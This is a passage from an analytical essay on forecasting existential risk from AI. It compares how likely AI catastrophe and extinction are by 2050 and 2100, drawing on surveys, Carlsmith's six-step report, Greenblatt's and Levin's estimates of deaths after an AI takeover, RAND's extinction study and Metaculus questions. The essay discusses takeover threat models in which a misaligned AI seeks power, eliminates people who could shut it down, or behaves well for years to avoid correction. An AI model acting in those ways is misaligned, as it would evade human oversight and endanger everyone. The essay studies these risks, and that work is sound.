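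He argues that settling other planets wouldn't help soon enough either. It would protect humanity from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth.

The explanation Thorstad takes most seriously is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people become richer, they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they spend more on safety. The hazard would first rise with wealth and then fall, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve. Thorstad objected that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the worst risks come from technology. He also doubted that governments would spend the ideal amount on safety, because each country would rather leave the expense to others.

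In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model, and they believe it now withstands Thorstad's criticism. Technology directly raises the hazard, but society can lower it by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then consumption is Ax and the hazard is proportional to:

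A^α × x^β, where β is greater than α, and α is greater than 0

Suppose a society uses new technology only to become safer and keeps its consumption at a fixed level C. Then x = C/A, and the hazard is proportional to A^(α−β). Since β is greater than α, the hazard falls as technology improves. In practice, people will want some of the extra consumption. The paper shows that if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people grow richer, the hazard still rises and then falls under the best policy.

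The new model addresses the objection about consumption but not the one about governments. Its result still depends on near-ideal policy, although the planner in the model may care very little about the distant future.

The time of perils debate bears only indirectly on equal answers, because it concerns every existential risk and the whole future of humanity, while the AI questions concern one source of risk and end in 2100. An AI risk of 1% per century would leave the action Thorstad considers with only modest value, but it would be low enough for nearly equal answers to be coherent.

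The danger must also pass quickly, which is a harder requirement to meet. Thorstad would count a two-century time of perils as short, but it would leave plenty of danger between 2050 and 2100. Shulman, too, expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero "within a few centuries". Growing wealth therefore gives little support to equal answers for 2050 and 2100, unless transformative AI produces centuries' worth of growth in a decade or two.

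That leaves AI itself as the main reason to expect a rapid fall in risk. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the idea that AI could end the perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of one entity able to manage the risks, but he sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. His arguments weaken the other explanations but don't settle whether AI would become safe soon after it arrives. The argument that it would is plausible, but it relies on reasoning about systems nobody has built.

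### When concerned and sceptical forecasters expect the danger

People who disagree about the size of AI risk also disagree about when it will come. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration held in April and May 2023, in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

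The participants read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The median probability was 40% among the concerned participants and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned participants placed most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium.

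It is tempting to conclude that the groups mainly disagree about timing. But the outcome changed along with the horizon, so the figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the extra nine centuries and how much from the milder harms. For the concerned group, 20% divided by 40% is 0.5. That is the product of a horizon ratio and a severity ratio, and since neither can exceed 1, each must be at least 0.5. For the sceptics, the product is 0.004, which says almost nothing about either ratio. (Group medians also needn't match the beliefs of any one participant.)

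If a sceptic spread the 30% evenly over the thousand years, the chance of one of the wider harms by 2100 would be about 2.7%. That is more than twenty times the median sceptic's figure for existential catastrophe, so severity would matter a great deal as well as timing. This sceptic should also give a much lower probability for 2050 than for 2100. Someone who spreads the danger over a millennium but answers 0.12% for both dates has the same problem as a worried person with long timelines who answers 10% for both.

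The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

Some of the sceptics argued that such AI might lack the physical abilities to cause great harm, and that many tasks would still require humans. For someone who thinks this way, the transition window may not open when very capable AI arrives. It might open centuries later, if AI takes over the direction of events. A timeline explains someone's answers only if it is for the event they think is dangerous.

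A median date of 2045 doesn't by itself justify equal answers for 2050 and 2100 either. Someone with that median gives a 50% chance that AI will displace humans after 2045 or never. If the danger comes with the displacement, their two answers should be close only if most of that 50% falls before 2050, after 2100, or on never.

### What timelines in 2026 imply

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree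 that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. Assuming it does, they gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives the overall probability of arrival by each date. The last row also uses a 10% chance of disaster soon after arrival, assumed for illustration.

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 |
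|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Disaster | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The horizon ratio between 2050 and 2100 is 0.5. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047, so their ratio would be a little above 0.5. These timelines are much too long to make a person's answers for 2050 and 2100 nearly equal. Someone who shares them and answers 10% for both dates either thinks AGI arriving after 2050 would be much safer or has not connected their timeline to their risk estimates.

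The calculation assumes that the period of risk starts when AGI arrives. Multiplying group medians only approximates any one expert's view, and the 10% could be higher in some scenarios than in others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a later survey that asked about risks under specific scenarios of AI progress.

Some forecasters expect AGI sooner than this panel does, and their views have changed quickly. Only one of the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Equal answers that rest on a person's timelines should have become harder to defend if their expected date moved later in 2025,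 and easier if it moved earlier in 2026.

Forecasts of this kind often concern different milestones. The AI Futures Project predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen well before AI outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists using the same words for very different forecasts as a common error. Someone who uses an early date for automated coding, but thinks the danger comes with AGI, will make their answers for 2050 and 2100 too similar.

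Another error on Ord's list is to keep a single date and forget the uncertainty around it. Suppose someone's median date for transformative AI is 2035. If they treat that date as certain, their answers for 2050 and 2100 should be the same. But they might also give a 20% chance that it arrives between 2050 and 2100 and a 5% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Then the chance that it arrives is 75% by 2050 and 95% by 2100, a horizon ratio of 0.79. With a 10% chance of disaster on arrival, they should answer 7.5% and 9.5%. So someone can give equal answers by mistake, without feeling any dread, if they forget the 25% chance that AI comes after 2050 or not at all.

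## When is extinction almost as likely as a lesser AI catastrophe?

Whatever a person believes about timing, they can coherently give AI catastrophe and extinction nearly equal probabilities only if they think a catastrophe would very likely escalate to extinction.

If any extinction follows quickly, then for a given deadline:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × escalation probability

The severity ratio then equals the escalation probability. Someone who answers 10% for catastrophe and 9.5% for extinction thinks an AI catastrophe would have a 95% chance of ending in extinction. The table splits that person's probability by how many people AI kills. The last column shows someone who also gives catastrophe 10% but expects large disasters to be rarer than small ones, as with wars and earthquakes.

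| Share of humanity that AI kills | Two peaks | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10%, or nobody | 90% | 90% |
| 10% to 50% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 50% to 95% | 0.1% | 3% |
| More than 95%, with survivors | 0.2% | 1% |
| Everyone | 9.5% | 1% |
| **Severity ratio** | **0.95** | **0.1** |

On the first view, the probability has two peaks, one where AI kills few people or none and one where it kills everyone, with very little probability in between. A familiar example is the belief that a very powerful AI will bring either immediate death for everyone or something close to utopia. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes this belief, calls it extremely simplified, and rejects it.

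The ratio depends only on how likely extinction is compared with a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so a person can think AI will almost certainly be harmless and still have a ratio near 1. But to have the same ratio as a worried person, a sceptic must be more confident that AI won't cause a catastrophe with survivors. Answers of 10% and 9.5% leave 0.5% for such catastrophes, while a sceptic's answers of 0.1% and 0.095% leave only 0.005%, or one chance in 20,000. That 0.005% has to cover every way AI could kill between a tenth of humanity and nearly all of it, including wars that AI starts and pandemics that terrorists design with its help.

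### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, divides the danger into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that makes plans and understands what it could gain from power. Carlsmith gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

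Several reviewers of the report, including the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave their own figures. The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked a group of superforecasters for estimates on the six steps, and their final medians date from May 2023.

| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 80% |
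| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% |

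Multiplying the first four figures gives the probability of more than $1 trillion of damage. For Carlsmith this is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or 13.5%. Multiplying that result by the fifth figure gives the probability that nearly everyone loses power, and multiplying again by the sixth gives the probability of existential catastrophe.

| Outcome by 2070 | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
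|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 13.5% | 47% | 10% |
| Disempowerment of nearly all humans | 5.4% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 44% | 0.2% |

All three columns satisfy the extension rule, but only Kokotajlo's is flat throughout. Carlsmith's last two figures are nearly equal, but his first is two and a half times as high. The superforecasters give $1 trillion of damage almost as high a probability as Carlsmith does, but they think disempowerment is only a twentieth as likely as that damage.

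The first four steps cancel out of the ratio between the probabilities of the worst and mildest outcomes. Kokotajlo's ratio is 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.93, and it would still be 0.93 if he gave the first step a probability of 1% instead of 77%. His three answers would then all be about 0.6%. Kokotajlo's answers are nearly equal because he expects a huge failure to lead almost inevitably to disempowerment, and he could believe that even if he thought such a failure was very unlikely.

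Kokotajlo and Carlsmith differ most on the fifth step. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from disempowering everyone. But he adds that things would look dire in a world that had let AI do so much damage, and he isn't confident it would recover. Kokotajlo thinks there are many ways the world could fail to get a useful warning, and he doubts it would respond well to one.

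Kokotajlo's direct estimate of the overall probability of existential catastrophe was 65%, while his steps imply 44%. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, while their steps imply 0.2%. These gaps needn't be contradictions, since Carlsmith says the six steps give only a lower bound. They exclude, for example, a catastrophe in which someone deploys a dangerous system that never looked attractive. People may also fail to adjust their later figures to the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, which is one reason Kokotajlo distrusts long chains. The superforecasters' two figures may also differ because the product of the median forecasts for each step needn't match the median overall forecast.

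Carlsmith also asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, so the steps reflect his reasoning in 2021.

### Losing power without dying

None of Carlsmith's three outcomes matches catastrophe or extinction as the four headline questions define them. A disaster can do $1 trillion of damage and kill very few people. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, yet the pandemic killed far less than a tenth of humanity. His 40% for the fifth step is therefore not the probability that mass death escalates to extinction.

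Disempowerment also differs from death because humans could lose control of the future without any of them being killed. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain most of its power peacefully, for instance by selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also remove its tendency to harm people directly without removing its other ways of seeking power.

The sixth step is mostly a value judgment about that outcome. The superforecasters gave it 40%, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave it 50%, partly because he thought the values of such AI might be better than human values. Carlsmith gave it 95%. These people could picture the same future and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives existential catastrophe a lower probability than disempowerment therefore doesn't necessarily expect more survivors.

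The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the same distinction in 2023. He saw a good chance of bad futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites his 20% guess that most humans will die, and by "most" he said he meant more than half. But he also said he had been imprecise in treating "most humans die" and "extinction" as about equally likely for deaths with causes other than takeover.

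Getting from Carlsmith's figures to a probability of extinction therefore takes one more number, the chance that people die out after they lose power.

### The argument that AI would finish the job

An AI that deliberately killed a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would have to overcome resistance from armies, governments and anyone able to unplug a data centre. The survivors might still try to switch it off or build a rival, so it would have a reason to kill them too, and by then it would probably have the means. If humans didn't stop such an AI early, they therefore wouldn't stop it at all.

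Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, defend a strong version of this view in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they start from the claim that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. They think conflict between humans and superintelligent AI is nearly inevitable, and that the AI would win as easily as a modern chess program beats the best human players.

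Soares had argued earlier, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI could kill everyone without seeing humans as a threat. An AI with no interest in humanity would still want energy, and it could take energy from both the sun and living things on Earth. Using up the sun would kill everyone anyway. He calls the answer to the title's question "overdetermined" because there are several such reasons.

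A comment apparently by Yudkowsky, on Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, applies this directly to the severity ratio. The market concerns deaths within a three-month period. The commenter wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. The commenter thought it unlikely that half a billion people would die and the market could still pay out. The most likely way for that to happen would be someone using an AI short of superintelligence to make a pandemic, and the commenter wasn't sure that this would count.

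The argument for escalation is strongest when a very capable AI acts deliberately and is not yet secure. It is weaker if a less capable AI attempts a takeover and fails after killing hundreds of millions of people, or if people use AI as a weapon against one another. It is also weaker after an AI has won completely, because the survivors are no longer dangerous.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done in many genocides, and would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a reason to expect extinction eventually, but not by a particular date, so someone who expects a patient AI should give extinction by 2100 a lower probability than catastrophe by 2100.

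### How many people would die after a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, the chance of human extinction would be about 25% and, on average, about half of all living people would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them all, probably as a side effect of building industry on a vast scale. It might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Even a very weak motive to keep humans alive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

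He gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have such a motive. It might care slightly about people or expect another party, such as an alien civilization, to reward it for keeping them alive. He gives about a 20% chance that a weak motive would fail, because the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get around to such a minor priority. After further adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion causes extinction at 15%.

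Greenblatt adds about 4 points for AIs that want to kill people, perhaps because training left them with odd preferences about humans. He adds about 5 more for killing that helps the AI win or keep power. The takeover itself could also kill a large part of humanity without causing extinction. A weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one because it would have more trouble winning by other means.

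These numbers imply a limit on the severity ratio. In takeovers that fall short of extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. For the average to be that high, at least 28% of those takeovers must kill more than a tenth of humanity. (The minimum occurs if these takeovers kill almost everybody and all the others kill exactly a tenth.) Then:

P(more than a tenth die, given takeover) ≥ 25% + 75% × 28% ≈ 46%

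Dividing 25% by 46% gives a ratio of at most about 0.55, assuming the deaths come quickly enough to count as a catastrophe. The ratio could be as low as 0.25 if every takeover killed more than a tenth of humanity. Greenblatt also counts any extinction within 300 years of the takeover, so his figure for extinction by a deadline in this century might be lower than 25%.

For illustration, if we use Greenblatt's 25% as the missing number in Carlsmith's chain, Carlsmith's 5.4% for disempowerment becomes 1.4% for extinction. The same calculation reduces Kokotajlo's 44% to 11%, so his column would no longer be flat if he accepted Greenblatt's estimate.

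The result depends heavily on whether AI would care a little about people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, because developers who could make an AI care about humans would probably also have prevented the takeover. By Greenblatt's reasoning, an AI that didn't care would very probably cause extinction, so this reader should expect most takeovers to end in extinction. No experiment has settled which of them is closer to the truth, and some of the proposed motives for sparing people involve trade with aliens.

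John-Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026, in a post collected in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He expects two peaks:

| Outcome | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant that AI keeps as if in a zoo | 29% |
| AI kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| AI kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

If AI takes over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions and lets the rest live.

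He also argues that a society under attack limits the damage until its defences fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. Hospitals hold down the death toll of a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army protects civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is defeated. But these examples are better evidence for a steep rise in deaths than for extinction. Past pandemics and genocides have generally left many survivors, and a jump from 2% dead to 30% dead would fall in the gap between Levin's peaks.

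Levin also compares AI disasters to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill around half the passengers. He thinks a similarly narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill around half of humanity.

Levin's last argument is that a rogue AI may not weigh its options like the one Greenblatt describes. He writes that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. An AI in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests and sparing them would take very few resources.

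Even Levin's estimate doesn't make catastrophe and extinction equally likely. If all of his middle 8% involved the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the severity ratio would be 29/37, or 0.78. It would be higher if some of those disasters killed fewer people, and lower if the zoo held more than a few thousand. At a ratio of 0.78, someone who gives catastrophe 10% should give extinction about 8%. If Levin's upper peak stayed at 29%, the middle would have to shrink from 8% to about 1.5% for the ratio to reach 0.95.

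### The difficulty of killing everyone

Some forecasters doubt that AI could cause extinction even if it tried. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, a participant in a large forecasting tournament thought this was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction from AI.

A team at RAND, a research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined in detail how difficult it would be for AI to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It considered only whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to.

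Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and scattered. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

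Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could leave the whole planet uninhabitable.

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapses. Vermeer says it is plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The team therefore could not rule out extinction, though its findings suggest that extinction would be much harder to cause than a lesser catastrophe.

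This matters most for the severity ratio if an AI has some of the four things but lacks the others. An AI that could launch nuclear weapons but depended on human engineers might kill billions and then stop working. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that a transformative AI (TAI) would risk destroying itself if it killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain, including chip production. A careful AI would therefore wait until machines could do this work, which might delay extinction past a deadline without preventing it. A reckless one might produce the kind of halfway disaster that Levin thinks unlikely.

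RAND's scenarios also all require an AI that sets out to cause extinction, and Vermeer says none of them could happen by accident. Soares and Greenblatt instead consider an AI that transforms the planet for its own purposes, with people dying as a result. Isolated communities would survive a plague but not the loss of the oceans. The RAND study therefore deserves more weight if the AI has roughly today's tools than if it has an industry able to remake the Earth. Someone who expects the second kind of AI can accept most of RAND's findings and still give a high escalation probability.

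### Whether smaller disasters would provoke a response

People might also prevent extinction by learning from earlier failures. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will contain the damage. Governments might then pass laws, companies might recall products, and a frightening enough incident could lead to worldwide bans that nobody would accept today. He mentions that accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

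He also describes how this could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the early incidents. Careful companies might lose out to competitors if safe systems cost more or do less. Some misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment because they would expect people to catch and correct them if they misbehaved.

A strong response to smaller disasters makes extinction less likely, but it doesn't necessarily lower the severity ratio. If people reliably stop AI failures that have killed thousands, most failures will never become catastrophes. The few that do will be those that people's response has already failed to stop, and they may be very likely to lead to extinction. The ratio falls only if the response often succeeds after a tenth of humanity has died but before everyone has.

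One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers gave figures that fit this pattern. The reviewer expected warnings and corrections to prevent most large failures, and so gave the fourth step, $1 trillion of damage, only a 10% chance. But if such damage happened, the reviewer thought it had a 90% chance of growing into disempowerment. The resulting probabilities, 3.6% for the damage and 3.2% for disempowerment, are nearly as flat as Kokotajlo's, although the reviewer was far less worried. The superforecasters were optimistic about both steps, so their figures fell steeply.

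Soares, who also reviewed the report, thought that only a narrow range of ability would let an AI do enormous damage without also letting it defeat humanity. If he is right, disasters that kill hundreds of millions before people stop them should be rare, even if many smaller ones come first.

### How AI compares with other dangers

In its *Ragnarök Question Series*, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked users whether several kinds of catastrophe, if they kill at least a tenth of humanity, will reduce the population by 95% or more.

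| Cause of the catastrophe | Median chance of a 95% decline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 49% | 2025 |
| AI | 30% | mid-2026 |
| Biology | 7% | 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons | 5% | October 2024 |
| Climate | 1% | August 2025 |

Forecasters think a catastrophe is far more likely to escalate to extinction if it comes from AI than if it comes from biology, nuclear weapons or climate change. An AI might pursue the survivors, whereas a nuclear winter would end even if some people were still alive. The figure for nanotechnology is higher still. People who worry about nanotechnology often imagine tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, and this danger could also keep growing after the first disaster.

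The figure for AI has been unstable. In October 2024 the *Ragnarök* question about AI had a median of 68% and a mean of 60%, from 226 forecasters. With 241 forecasters, the Metaculus median was 45%, and the central range of answers ran from 13% to 86%. The median was 22% by August 2025 and 30% by mid-2026, with 329 forecasters. When opinions are this divided, a few new or revised answers can move the median a long way, so neither 68% nor 22% is good evidence of what forecasters as a whole believe. Disagreement can also be invisible in a median, as with the *Ragnarök* question about climate, which had a median of 1% but a mean of 6.6% in October 2024.

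None of these figures for AI would make catastrophe and extinction equally likely. With an escalation probability of 30%, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should put the probability of a 95% decline at 3%. Even the highest figure, 68%, would raise that to 6.8%. The probability of extinction itself should be lower, because a 95% decline would leave about 400 million people alive.

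Metaculus forecasts of distant disasters also deserve some caution. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compared the chance of a 95% population decline by 2100 from any cause, as implied by the Ragnarök questions, with the site's forecast of human extinction by 2100. The implied chance of the decline was about 12%, or 3.7% when Metaculus gave more weight to forecasters with better records, while the extinction forecast was 0.3%. One person could hold both views by expecting nearly every such decline to leave survivors, but different people answered the questions. Forecasters also can't lose points for underestimating the chance of extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

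The difference between AI and biology still matters because some AI catastrophes would be pandemics. Suppose a person gives an AI catastrophe a 10% probability and thinks that a fifth of such catastrophes would come from people using AI to design a pathogen, and the rest from AI takeovers. If 7% of the pandemics and 95% of the takeovers would escalate to extinction, the overall escalation probability is 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 95%, or about 77%, so the person should give extinction about 7.7%. If the question excludes pandemics that people start with AI's help, the same person should give nearly equal probabilities of 8% for catastrophe and 7.6% for extinction.

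## Can uncertainty about whether advanced AI is misaligned make every answer the same?

Some people defend equal answers because they believe that misaligned transformative AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and soon, while aligned AI would do hardly any harm. They are mainly uncertain about which kind people will build. Someone who believes this and gives misalignment a 10% chance should answer about 10% to all four questions.

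The conclusion follows from the belief because of what the person expects from a misaligned AI. Being unsure whether AI will be misaligned contributes nothing to the conclusion.

### Why the probability of misalignment cancels out

Let M stand for "transformative AI, whenever it arrives, is misaligned", and suppose for now that AI can cause a catastrophe only if M is true. Then, for each of the four outcomes:

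P(outcome) = P(M) × P(outcome | M)

The vertical bar means "given that". The horizon ratio for catastrophe is therefore:

[P(M) × P(catastrophe by 2050 | M)] / [P(M) × P(catastrophe by 2100 | M)]

P(M) multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it cancels, as it does in the severity ratio. The table shows what this means for three people.

| Person | P(M) | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
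|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, expects misaligned AI to kill everyone soon | 10% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 9.8% |
| Sceptical, expects the same of misaligned AI | 0.1% | 0.096% | 0.099% | 0.094% | 0.098% |
| Worried, expects later and milder disasters | 10% | 4% | 8% | 2% | 4% |

The first two people disagree by a factor of 100 about how likely misalignment is, yet their answers are equally flat. The first and third agree on that likelihood, but the third person's lowest answer is a quarter of their highest. That person thinks a misaligned AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100, and that half of these catastrophes would lead to extinction by the same deadline. The 40% and 80% are the chances of arrival implied by the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.

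For M to make the answers equal, a person must therefore think that a misaligned AI would very probably arrive and do its damage before 2050, and that the damage would very probably kill everyone. These are the same beliefs about timing and escalation, applied only to worlds where AI is misaligned.

Putting more into the definition of M can hide this. If M means "a misaligned AI arrives by 2040 and is able and willing to kill everyone at once", all four answers will be close to P(M). But P(M) is then the probability that all of those conditions hold, and a person who arrived at 10% by thinking only about how hard alignment is has estimated a different probability.

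P(M) does affect how high the answers are, which could account for much of the disagreement between people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced systems. The two groups seem to disagree about something close to M.

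The clusters are loose, however. Field's diagram of them includes any correlation of at least 0.25, so many people could still hold mixed views, and only about a tenth of the experts who received the survey answered it. The superforecasters who estimated Carlsmith's six steps are also a counterexample, since they were more pessimistic than he was about how hard safe systems would be to build but much more optimistic about what would follow. We can't tell from a low answer alone whether it comes from a low P(M) or from optimism about what would happen if M were true.

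### When most of the danger comes early

A worked example shows how a belief about M can produce answers that rise and then level off. Suppose P(M) is 10%, and a misaligned AI brings a constant hazard (the yearly chance of disaster if none has happened yet) of 20%, starting when it arrives. An AI that isn't misaligned brings no hazard at all. With h = 0.2 in the formula for total hazard, the probability of disaster within t years of arrival is:

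10% × (1 − exp(−0.2t))

| Years since arrival | Disaster by then | Chance that the AI is misaligned, if no disaster has happened | Average hazard, if no disaster has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 2% a year |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.9% | 0.8% a year |
| 10 | 8.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% a year |
| 25 | 9.9% | 0.07% | 0.015% a year |
| 75 | 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

(If the 20% applied once at the end of each year, the five-year figure would be 6.7% and the later ones would barely change.)

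The last column looks odd because the hazard is constant in each kind of world, at 20% if the AI is misaligned and zero if it isn't. Only the probability of each world changes. A disaster-free decade would be unusual with a misaligned AI and guaranteed with an aligned one, so anyone who lives through it should become more confident that the AI is aligned. Similarly, if a tenth of the bulbs in a warehouse have a defect that burns them out quickly, the failure rate drops after the first few months even though no bulb has become more reliable.

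The transition window raises the difficult question of why AI should become safe after it arrives. On this view, a person with equal answers can reply that AI doesn't have to become safe, because it was either safe or deadly all along and people find out which.

The example also shows how answers can level off at 10%. A constant hazard of 20% a year would, by itself, make disaster nearly certain within 25 years. Multiplying by P(M) lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. If P(M) were 100%, the probabilities for 25 and 75 years would be 99.3% and 100%, and their ratio would still be 0.99.

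If the hazard in misaligned worlds is lower, the probabilities are no longer nearly equal. At 1% a year, with the same 10% for P(M), the probability of disaster is 2.2% after 25 years and 5.3% after 75, a ratio of 0.42. For that ratio to be 0.93, a person has to think the hazard from a misaligned AI is about 11% a year.

The answers also depend on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrived at the end of 2045, the 2050 deadline would come only five years later. Even with a hazard of 20% a year, the answers would be 6.3% for 2050 and 10% for 2100.

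Quiet years are reassuring only if a misaligned AI would be likely to act during them. If it behaved well for 30 years to avoid correction, 25 quiet years after its arrival would be no evidence about M, and the whole 10% would still lie ahead. Carlsmith worried about a shorter delay of this kind.

### Disasters that don't need misaligned AI

So far M has been the only route to disaster. People could also use an obedient AI to cause one, for instance by having it design a pathogen. The full formula adds these cases:

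P(outcome) = P(M) × P(outcome | M) + P(not M) × P(outcome | not M)

Suppose a misaligned AI would eventually kill everyone, and one that isn't misaligned has a 3% chance of helping people cause a catastrophe with survivors by 2100. If P(M) is 10%, the probability of extinction is still 10%, but the probability of catastrophe rises to 12.7% (10% + 90% × 3%). The severity ratio therefore falls from 1 to 0.79.

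P(M) no longer cancels either, so the severity ratio depends on how worried the person is about misalignment:

| P(M) | Extinction | Catastrophe | Severity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 51.5% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 10% | 12.7% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.03 |

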